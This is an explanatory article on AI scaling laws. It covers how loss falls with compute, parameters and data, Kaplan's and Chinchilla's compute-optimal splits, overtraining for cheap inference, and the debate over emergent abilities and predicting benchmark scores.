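# AI scaling laws and the balance between compute and efficiency in future capability growth

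## What do scaling laws measure, and what do compute and efficiency mean?

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that relates a trained model's error to its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers obtain the formula by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. They have found such curves for language models, image classifiers, speech recognisers and translation systems. Developers can use a curve to estimate what a larger training run will achieve before they pay for it, and forecasters use the same curves to ask how far AI systems will improve as computing power grows.

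The curves also show that each further cut in error requires multiplying the amount of computation, not just adding a fixed amount. Developers can keep reducing error by buying more computation or by getting more out of each operation. The future pace of AI depends largely on how these two approaches compare and how long each can continue.

### Loss, parameters and tokens

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. After "The kettle began to", for example, a model might give "boil" a probability of 0.5 and "whistle" 0.25, and spread the remainder over the thousands of other tokens in its vocabulary. The model's error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. If that token is "boil", the error is about 0.69, and if it is "whistle", the error is about 1.39. If the model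 had given the correct token a probability of 1, the error would be zero.

The loss is the average of these errors over a large body of text, usually text that the model did not see in training. A lower loss is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports it in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. No model can reduce the loss on real text to zero, because the text before a word can allow more than one continuation. The reducible loss is the part above the lowest achievable loss.

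The model calculates the probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters, and the number of parameters, N, measures the model's size. Training runs text through the model, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. D is the number of tokens in the training text.

### Why each gain costs a multiple of the last

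Write C for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. A power law then has the form

reducible loss = A / C^α

where A is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(reducible loss) = log A − α log C, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. On axes where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the results of small and large training runs therefore fall on one line, and a researcher can extend it with a ruler. The same form holds with N or D in place of C, provided nothing else is in short supply.

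Multiplying compute C by k divides the reducible loss by k^α, whatever the starting value of C. Kaplan and colleagues estimated α at about 0.05, so doubling compute lowers the loss by 3.4%. Cutting the loss by 10% takes 8.2 times the compute. Cutting the remaining loss by another 10% takes a further factor of 8.2, or 68 times the original compute, and halving the original loss takes a factor of 2²⁰, about a million. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no term for irreducible loss, although they note that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Later work, especially the 2022 Chinchilla study, revised the numbers but still used power laws.

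Researchers had found this pattern before large language models made it well known. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of data that roughly doubled in size at each step. At each size they searched for the model that fitted best. The work took roughly 50 years of GPU time. In all four domains, error followed a power law in the amount of data once there was enough data for the models to do better than guessing.

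Existing theory mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured ones mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35. With an exponent of 0.5, four times the data halves the error. At the 0.35 that Hestness and colleagues measured for image classification, halving the error takes about seven times the data, and at the 0.066 they measured for models that predict words, it takes about 39,000 times (ignoring any floor on the error).

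Hestness and colleagues also found that better designs moved the line down without making it steeper. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, lowered the error of their character-predicting models by about 5% and barely changed the slope. At that slope, a 5% reduction in error has the same effect as using about 1.7 times as much data, whatever the model's size. If this held everywhere, one number would be enough to describe the value of an improvement. It may not hold, because Hestness and colleagues worked mainly with recurrent networks, and more recent experiments comparing these with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, have found different slopes.

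### Counting operations: C ≈ 6ND

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second is a rate, and measures how fast a chip works. For a transformer, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 comes from two stages of training. In the forward pass, the model turns text into predictions, mostly by multiplying matrices. The chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts the multiplication and addition separately because chip makers usually do the same when they state peak speeds, so the compute a model needs can be compared with the speed of a chip.

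Training then requires a backward pass to calculate how changing each parameter would affect the loss. For each matrix, this takes two more multiplications of the same size as the forward one. The first calculates the adjustment to the matrix's own parameters. The second calculates how the matrix's inputs affect the loss, which is used in the previous layer's calculation. Together they use 4 FLOP per parameter per token, which, added to the 2 from the forward pass, makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

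The rule ignores most of the attention mechanism, through which the model compares tokens with one another and which needs more compute as the text gets longer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* on running large models, shows that these comparisons outweigh the rest of the training arithmetic only when the text is longer than about eight times the width of the model, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, N has to count only the active parameters.

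For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 135 billion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 1.35 × 10¹¹, or 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. One can also calculate compute from the hardware used. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of a run that used 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100. At a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second and 30% utilisation, this also comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice; the rest is lost to waiting for data and for other chips. The research group EleutherAI puts the two methods in a single equation, in which the actual speed of the hardware multiplied by the training time equals 6ND. Outsiders who can find the values for either side can estimate a model's training compute when its developer has not published it.

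### From electricity to capability

Chips run on electricity, so the hardware side of that equation goes back one step further. A watt is a joule per second, and power multiplied by time gives energy. The full chain runs:

power × time × FLOP per joule × utilisation = training compute

training compute × compute-equivalent gain = effective compute

more effective compute → lower loss → usually, more capability

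xAI's Colossus was the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025 and needed about 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). At that power, it would use 2.6 × 10¹⁵ joules in 100 days. If all that energy went to chips with a peak efficiency of 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule, running at 30% utilisation, they would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The true figure would be lower because cooling and networking use some of the power.

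The compute-equivalent gain measures how much a software improvement reduces the compute needed for a given result. If an older method needed 3 × 10²² FLOP and a new one needs 10²² FLOP for the same result, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 3. Its run has an effective compute of 3 × 10²² FLOP relative to the older method. Epoch AI, in its newsletter Gradient Updates, likewise defines software progress as the fall in the training compute needed for the same capability. This includes progress from better data as well as better algorithms.

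Effective compute is a useful simplification that fails in at least two situations. The first is when an innovation is scale-dependent, meaning that it reduces the compute needed by a different factor at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²⁰. An efficiency gain is then hard to interpret unless its scale is stated. The second is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The small model reaches a given level of capability with far less compute, but only because the larger model has already been trained, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train it. Epoch AI also points out that distillation does not let a developer whose largest run used 10²⁵ FLOP exceed its previous best capabilities with another 10²⁵, as a true gain in effective compute would.

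The step from loss to capability is less exact than the others. A power law predicts a model's average error over text, not which programming tasks it can finish. Researchers measure capability separately. For example, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. Capability does generally rise as loss falls. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second International AI Safety Report that more computing power for initial training was still improving models' capabilities.

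### Three kinds of efficiency

People use the word "efficiency" for at least three ratios, and an improvement in one need not touch the others.

Hardware energy efficiency is the number of FLOP that a chip or data centre performs per joule. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), Nvidia's H100 performs up to 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule and Meta's MTIA up to 2.1 trillion. Suppose both could carry out the run of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP at 30% utilisation while drawing full power. The H100s would use about 5,400 kilowatt-hours and the MTIAs about 3,600, a third less energy for the same model, text, loss and number of FLOP. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones also saves energy, because the chip performs the same number of multiplications but uses less energy for each.

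Software efficiency is capability per training FLOP. If a cleaner dataset lets a developer get the same result from half as many tokens, it halves the training compute, C, on any chip. Energy use usually falls in proportion. But if a new method halves the FLOP and also halves utilisation because the chips spend more time waiting on memory, the run takes as long as before. Waiting chips still draw power, so much of the energy saving disappears.

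Inference efficiency is capability per FLOP spent on an answer. A trained model needs only the forward pass, so each token it reads or writes takes about 2N FLOP, a third of what training on a token takes. By that count, a model that has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training has used as much compute for inference as for training. The number of tokens per answer has mattered more since developers began letting models write out intermediate steps before they reply. Bengio and colleagues credit this with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Such a model gives better answers for the same training compute, but uses more inference compute on every question.

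FLOP are also a poorer measure of inference than of training, because producing text one token at a time depends heavily on how fast chips can fetch numbers from memory and pass them to each other. Epoch AI's *Publications* include a November 2026 estimate that accounts for memory and communication. By that estimate, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

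### If one link slows

The best-known argument for relying on compute is a short essay, Sutton (2019). *The Bitter Lesson* reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation eventually win by a large margin. Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them were constant, so they build human knowledge into their programs, and simpler methods overtake those programs when far more computation becomes available. The usual example is chess, where earlier programs had tried to encode grandmasters' understanding, but Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching enormous numbers of positions on special hardware. Software still matters, since search and learning are algorithms too, and Sutton prefers them because they keep improving as computation grows. But the argument depends on computation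 continuing to get cheaper.

Bengio and colleagues list shortages of data or energy among the reasons why progress could slow before 2030. The factors that make up effective compute multiply together, so faster growth in one can in principle make up for a shortfall in another. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the power needs of the leading machines doubled every year and their performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, so their computing speed grew about 2.7 times a year. If power stopped growing, computing speed would grow by a factor of only 1.34 a year. To keep effective compute on its old path without longer training runs, software would have to supply an extra doubling every year on top of the progress it already makes.

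If growth in one factor slows, the others might make up for some of it. Estimates of software progress run to several-fold a year, with very wide error bars, so another doubling is not obviously unrealistic. But the factors may not be independent. If much of the measured software progress comes from methods that save more compute at larger scale, slower growth in compute would slow software progress too.

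## How should a training budget be divided between model size and data?

Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. For example, 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP will train 280 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, or 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion. Loss is higher than it needs to be if the model is too small to represent many of the patterns in its text, or if it is trained on too little text to learn them. The compute-optimal split, which gives the lowest loss for the budget, lies between these extremes. Two teams measured it, in 2020 and 2022, and gave developers very different advice.

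### Kaplan's advice: spend it on parameters

Kaplan and colleagues fitted separate power laws for model size and data. When text was plentiful, the loss fell as N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters lowered it by about 5%. When the model was large and text was scarce, the loss fell as D^−0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the dataset. Larger models also learned more from each token, reaching a given loss after fewer training steps. Training a small model until it stopped improving was therefore a poor use of compute, so they advised training a very large model and stopping well before its loss levelled off.

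In their fit, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27. With 100 times the compute, a developer following this rule would train a model 29 times larger on only 3.5 times as much text. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), the rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and also trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.1 per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on only 270 billion tokens, or 0.5 per parameter.

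### Chinchilla's advice: scale both together

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded that these models were far too big for their training budgets. The team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the best split between model size and data.

The first estimate in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" came from training a range of model sizes, each for four different lengths. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, the run with the lowest loss gave the best model size and number of training tokens. The best size grew as C^0.50, where C is training compute.

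In the second method, the researchers trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. They trained the smaller models on more text, so that every run at a given budget used the same compute. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to final loss against model size to find the size with the lowest loss. That size grew in proportion to C^0.49, where C is the compute budget.

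For the third estimate, they fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs and found that the optimal number of parameters grows as C^0.46. All three exponents are close to 0.5, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times the compute, both should be roughly ten times as large. The usual rule of thumb, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats, is 20 tokens per parameter.

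### Deriving the best split

The formula from the third method is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. A/N^α is the added loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the added loss from training it on a finite amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

With compute fixed at C = 6ND, choosing N also fixes D, because D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves only one unknown:

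L(N) = E + A·N^−α + B·(6N/C)^β

Raising N shrinks the model penalty. It also leaves less text, so the data penalty grows. At the minimum the slope with respect to N is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, making the model 1% larger removes exactly as much loss as the matching 1% cut in text adds. Replacing D with C/(6N) once more and solving for N gives

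N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The exponents α and β alone determine how fast model size N and data D should grow with compute. If they are equal, both N and D should grow as the square root of compute. A and B affect the split through G, which sets how many tokens to use per parameter. E does not affect the split.

### Gopher against Chinchilla

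To test their prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting both models into the published formula gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Floor, E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Model penalty, A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
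| Data penalty, B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Most of Gopher's reducible loss comes from having too little training text. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, which adds 0.03 to the loss, but its extra text removes almost 0.09. Chinchilla's training run used 17% more compute than Gopher's by the 6ND rule, although Hoffmann and colleagues, who counted operations more fully, treat the two as equal. The difference hardly matters, because 17% more compute would lower the reducible loss by only about 2%, and the formula predicts a fall of 19% from Gopher to Chinchilla.

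Chinchilla also outscored Gopher on tests, with 67.6% to 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 65.1% to 54.4% on BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks. Because it is a quarter of Gopher's size, it also needs about a quarter of the compute to generate each token of an answer. The gains may not come entirely from the change in model size and data, because the team also changed the optimiser and slightly altered the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. The team had only these two large-scale runs to compare. They also warned that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test passages, so they put less weight on Chinchilla's raw text-prediction scores.

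### What the replication corrected

At Chinchilla's training budget, the published formula gives a smaller model trained on more data than Chinchilla was. The equations above give 32 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens, or 93 tokens per parameter. With the exponents to four decimal places, they give 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 tokens per parameter. The other two methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter.

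Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) explained why in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered the data from a chart in the original paper, reading each run's model size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They then refitted the formula to 240 runs and found two mistakes in the published fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the quantity being minimised smaller and caused their fitting program to stop too early. They had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

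The early stop also made the reported confidence interval too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the mistake.

The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. At Chinchilla's budget, they give an optimum of 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, very nearly the model the team trained. They also shrink Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher, with losses of 1.97 and 2.00 respectively. These constants are still imprecise, and B, for example, has a standard error of about 1,290.

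The shape of the formula is also open to question. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted a separate curve for each model size to the same recovered data. This cut the squared error to about a sixth, as expected with so many more constants to adjust, but the data exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 instead of holding at one value. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way Kaplan's formula couples N and D. On one set of runs, this roughly halves the error inside the measured range (0.41 against 0.77) but hardly reduces it in the farthest extrapolation (2.32 against 2.46). The formula is good enough to choose a split, but its predictions far outside the data deserve less trust.

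### Why the two teams disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had made short runs look worse than they were by using one long learning-rate schedule for every run. The learning rate sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is, and developers usually lower it gradually over a run. With one long schedule, the loss measured partway through was higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended there.

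Porian and colleagues tested the idea by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting the set-up one piece at a time, over more than 900 training runs. Their starting exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's raw figure was 0.88, before an adjustment for batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates to its parameters).

| Set-up, each change added to the last | Exponent a in N ∝ C^a |
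|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The learning-rate decay that Hoffmann suspected changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final set-up reaches 0.50 without it. The warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises from zero, mattered more. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size. Small models had to train on more text than they should have needed just to finish it, so the best amount of text appeared to grow very slowly from that inflated starting point.

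The largest change came from how the teams counted parameters and compute. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers, and the compute used by the output layer, which turns such lists back into probabilities. Both are negligible in a large model, but the output layer accounts for roughly 90% of the compute in Porian's smallest models. The omitted share shrinks as models grow, so the partial count rises faster than the full count, and an exponent fitted to it comes out too high.

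*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) showed that leaving out embedding parameters, at the small model sizes Kaplan used, could explain most of the gap between the two results. Pearce and Song removed the embedding parameters from Chinchilla's formula and simulated 20 models across Kaplan's range, from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. The exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. By their formula, embeddings make up half of the parameters in a model with 20 million and about 0.3% in one with 70 billion.

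Chinchilla's advice holds under both explanations, and developers who had followed Kaplan's could get a lower loss from the same budget by changing the split. But the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter was measured with particular methods and text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality text. Barkeshli and colleagues found early signs of a shift toward more text. When they used a different rule for setting initial parameters and learning rates, the best size of their small models grew as C^0.42 and the best amount of text as C^0.58.

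### What halving the loss costs

The formula also gives the price of further progress. To halve the reducible loss while keeping the split optimal, a developer has to halve both penalties. Halving the model penalty takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times the parameters. Halving the data penalty takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times the tokens. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it has to grow about 90-fold. In general, the reducible loss along the optimal path falls as C^−γ, with

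γ = αβ/(α+β)

which is 0.154 for the published constants. It is smaller than either α or β because the compute has to pay for both ingredients. Starting from Chinchilla, a halving would take roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and lower the total loss from 1.94 to 1.81.

The compute needed for a halving depends heavily on the exponent. The corrected constants give an exponent of 0.178, at which a halving takes about 49 times the compute, while at 0.093 it would take about 1,700 times. So a modest error in fitting the curve can change the estimated compute for the next gain by a factor of several.

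Exponents from different papers often measure different things, so comparing them does not reliably show whose models scale best. Kaplan's 0.05 describes the whole loss, while Chinchilla's 0.154 describes only the part above the floor. When Pearce and Song fitted a curve with no floor to data simulated from Chinchilla's formula, again counting parameters Kaplan's way, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, even though the underlying law had not changed. Barkeshli and colleagues saw the same effect in six models from the Pythia family, where leaving out the floor cut the exponent for model size nearly in half.

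The training text also affects scaling exponents, so a steeper curve may just mean that the text is easier to learn. Barkeshli and colleagues obtained a compute exponent of 0.212 from two-layer transformers trained on educational web pages. This is higher than the 0.16 to 0.178 they got from Chinchilla's data, depending on how they fitted it, but it doesn't show that a two-layer network is the better design. They also trained small models on artificial text in which each token depended only on the one before, and found an exponent for model size of about 0.98, compared with about 0.5 for real text in a similar set-up.

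Tokenisers cause a further problem because the loss is an average per token. If one model's tokeniser splits a passage into 100 tokens and another's splits it into 80, the second model makes fewer but harder predictions, and its loss per token is higher even if it predicts the whole passage equally well. Vocabulary size also changes the number of embedding parameters, which matters a lot in small models. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the constants in their laws depend on the vocabulary and tokeniser and so have no fundamental meaning. A fair comparison requires the same text, the same tokeniser and the same way of counting parameters.

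### Why developers go past the optimum

The compute-optimal split minimises the cost of training and ignores the cost of use, about 2N FLOP per token, which is lower for a smaller model. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore fixed the loss that a developer wants and looked for the model that reaches it with the lowest total

6·N·D_training + 2·N·D_inference

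Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, can match Chinchilla's loss by training on 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training then takes 30% more compute, or about 1.8 × 10²³ extra FLOP, but each token in use takes 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP less, so the smaller model uses less compute overall after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size needs 21 times the text and more than five times the training compute to match it. Below about 11 billion parameters, the model penalty alone exceeds Chinchilla's reducible loss, so by the formula no amount of text would be enough.

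Sardana and colleagues describe a developer who plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects users to run 2 trillion tokens through it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer would cut the total compute by 17%. They used the original Chinchilla constants, which contain errors, so the exact savings are uncertain. The developer also has to guess the demand before training starts.

Counting only FLOP understates the case for small models, because hardware utilisation may be only about 1% while a model generates an answer, compared with around 50% in training. Sardana and colleagues compared a Chinchilla-style model of 70 billion parameters with cheaper models of equal quality, assuming 2 trillion tokens of use. The Chinchilla-style model needed only 1.3% more FLOP than the model with the lowest total compute, but it cost 36% more than the cheapest model.

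Training a small model on more text helps only if the model keeps learning. "Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" tested this by training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. The loss kept falling throughout, although only the smallest model was trained at the 10,000 ratio. At high ratios, the gains were smaller than the usual formula predicts when it is fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, as in the Chinchilla study.

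Meta's Llama models show how far practice has moved from the Chinchilla ratio. The first 7-billion-parameter version, in 2023, trained on 1 trillion tokens, or about 140 per parameter. Llama 2 doubled the number of tokens. Llama 3, in 2024, used 15 trillion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, more than 90 times the Chinchilla ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats such overtraining as a deliberate way to get a small model that is cheap to run.

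Training on more text also makes it harder to tell why models improve. Llama 3 is better than Llama 2 partly because it trained on far more text and partly because the data and design changed. Sardana and colleagues warn that the standard formula overestimates how much the extra text contributed, so anyone who uses it to separate these causes will underestimate how much better methods helped.

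## Does lower prediction error mean a more capable model?

Most of the text used to calculate a model's average loss has little to do with any one task, so the loss can fall steadily while the score on a task jumps, rises slowly or stays the same. Chinchilla, for example, clearly beat Gopher on the MMLU exam questions with only a slightly lower predicted loss. How loss translates into a task score depends on the task and how researchers grade it.

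### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a model must get all k steps of a task right, and it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability p^k.

| Success per step, p | 1 step | 5 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 98% | 98% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

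Raising a model's success rate per step from 95% to 99% adds four percentage points to its success rate on a one-step task and 53 points on a 50-step task. Below that range, a model can improve without a visible change in its test score. A model with 90% success per step would more often than not score zero on a test of 100 such 50-step tasks, so a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability.

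If a task has k steps, each a single token that the model gets right with probability p, the loss per step is ℓ = −ln p and the success rate on the whole task is e^(−kℓ). If the loss falls as a power of training compute C, so that ℓ = A/C^α, the success rate is e^(−kA/C^α), which is an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Adding steps moves the curve to the right but does not make it steeper. A task with ten times as many steps needs a loss per step ten times lower to reach the same success rate.

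The steepness depends on the exponent α. Raising the success rate from 5% to 60% requires a 5.9-fold fall in ℓ. If α is 1, that takes about six times the compute and the gain would look sudden, but with Chinchilla's exponent of 0.154 for reducible loss, it takes about 100,000 times the compute and the gain would look slow. A sudden jump therefore requires the loss on the task's tokens to fall much faster than the average loss. This is possible because those tokens can make up a tiny share of ordinary text, as the answers to arithmetic problems do.

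### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of apparent jumps in ability. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

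It can be premature to declare a task out of reach because a current model fails it. One example is the Word in Context test, in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute.

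Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps in measured ability result from how answers are scored. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. One gives credit only for an exactly correct string of text, and the other only when the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

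"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how performance is measured, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The same outputs showed smooth improvement when scored by how many edits each answer needed instead of how many answers were perfect. With more test questions, even the small models showed above-chance accuracy. The paper also produced a jump deliberately, using simple networks that reconstruct images. Their average error fell smoothly with size, but the number of images counted as successfully reconstructed rose abruptly when success meant falling below an error cutoff.

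Wei and colleagues had already found that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, loss improved even among models whose scores stayed near chance. They doubted that a lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps in scores, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to credit. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that grading only the model's top choice also creates a threshold. On several such tasks, LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

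Other experiments have found jumps that remain under different measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese counterpart. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer all began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a threshold. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models learned addition from different random starting points. Their results formed separate clusters even under a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. Whether a model acquires an ability can depend on chance in training as well as size. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since some also appear in continuous measures and in models' internal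 representations.

Schaeffer and colleagues' critique holds for many of the original examples, and they never claimed that emergent abilities were impossible. But someone who needs a correct sum gains nothing from an answer with most of its digits right. For that person the jump is real, even if the underlying improvement was gradual. Researchers can still use a finer measure to anticipate the jump.

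### Predicting test scores

On multiple-choice tests, accuracy also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options, which the p^k example leaves out. If a model raises its probability for the right answer from 0.10 to 0.20, its loss on that answer falls. But if its probability for one wrong option rises from 0.05 to 0.25 at the same time, its choice changes from correct to incorrect. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this effect across five model families in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* On the ARC Challenge science questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. The share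 was even lower for accuracy. Using the Brier score did not solve the problem, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

Many tasks do not improve predictably with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend. Small changes in method also affected the results. When loss was measured on one text collection, models trained on the RedPajama dataset improved faster on a question-answering test than models trained on the C4 dataset. When loss was measured on a collection of computer code, the order reversed. On another test, CommonsenseQA, one research group's experiments showed a clean trend and another's showed an up-and-down one.

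The 39% comes from one set of experiments and one kind of formula, so it isn't a general success rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss is a much better guide to capability when the pretraining data stay the same. Models with equal loss then tend to have equal capability, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokeniser. But developers change their data from one generation to the next, so this condition usually isn't met in the comparisons forecasters most want to make.

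In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used published test scores to work around differences between developers. They found that three underlying dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation in standard benchmark scores across 77 models from 21 families. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, it rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute.

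Ruan and colleagues used only weaker models to predict how stronger ones would perform on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Performance on these tasks rose smoothly but steeply, and predictions registered in advance also held for models released later. Ruan and colleagues used the same method to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, a system that acts over many rounds, although this test held out only a handful of models. The method needs the stronger model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. It shows that abilities rise together, but a developer needs to know more than that before paying for a training run. Predictions from compute alone were considerably worse.

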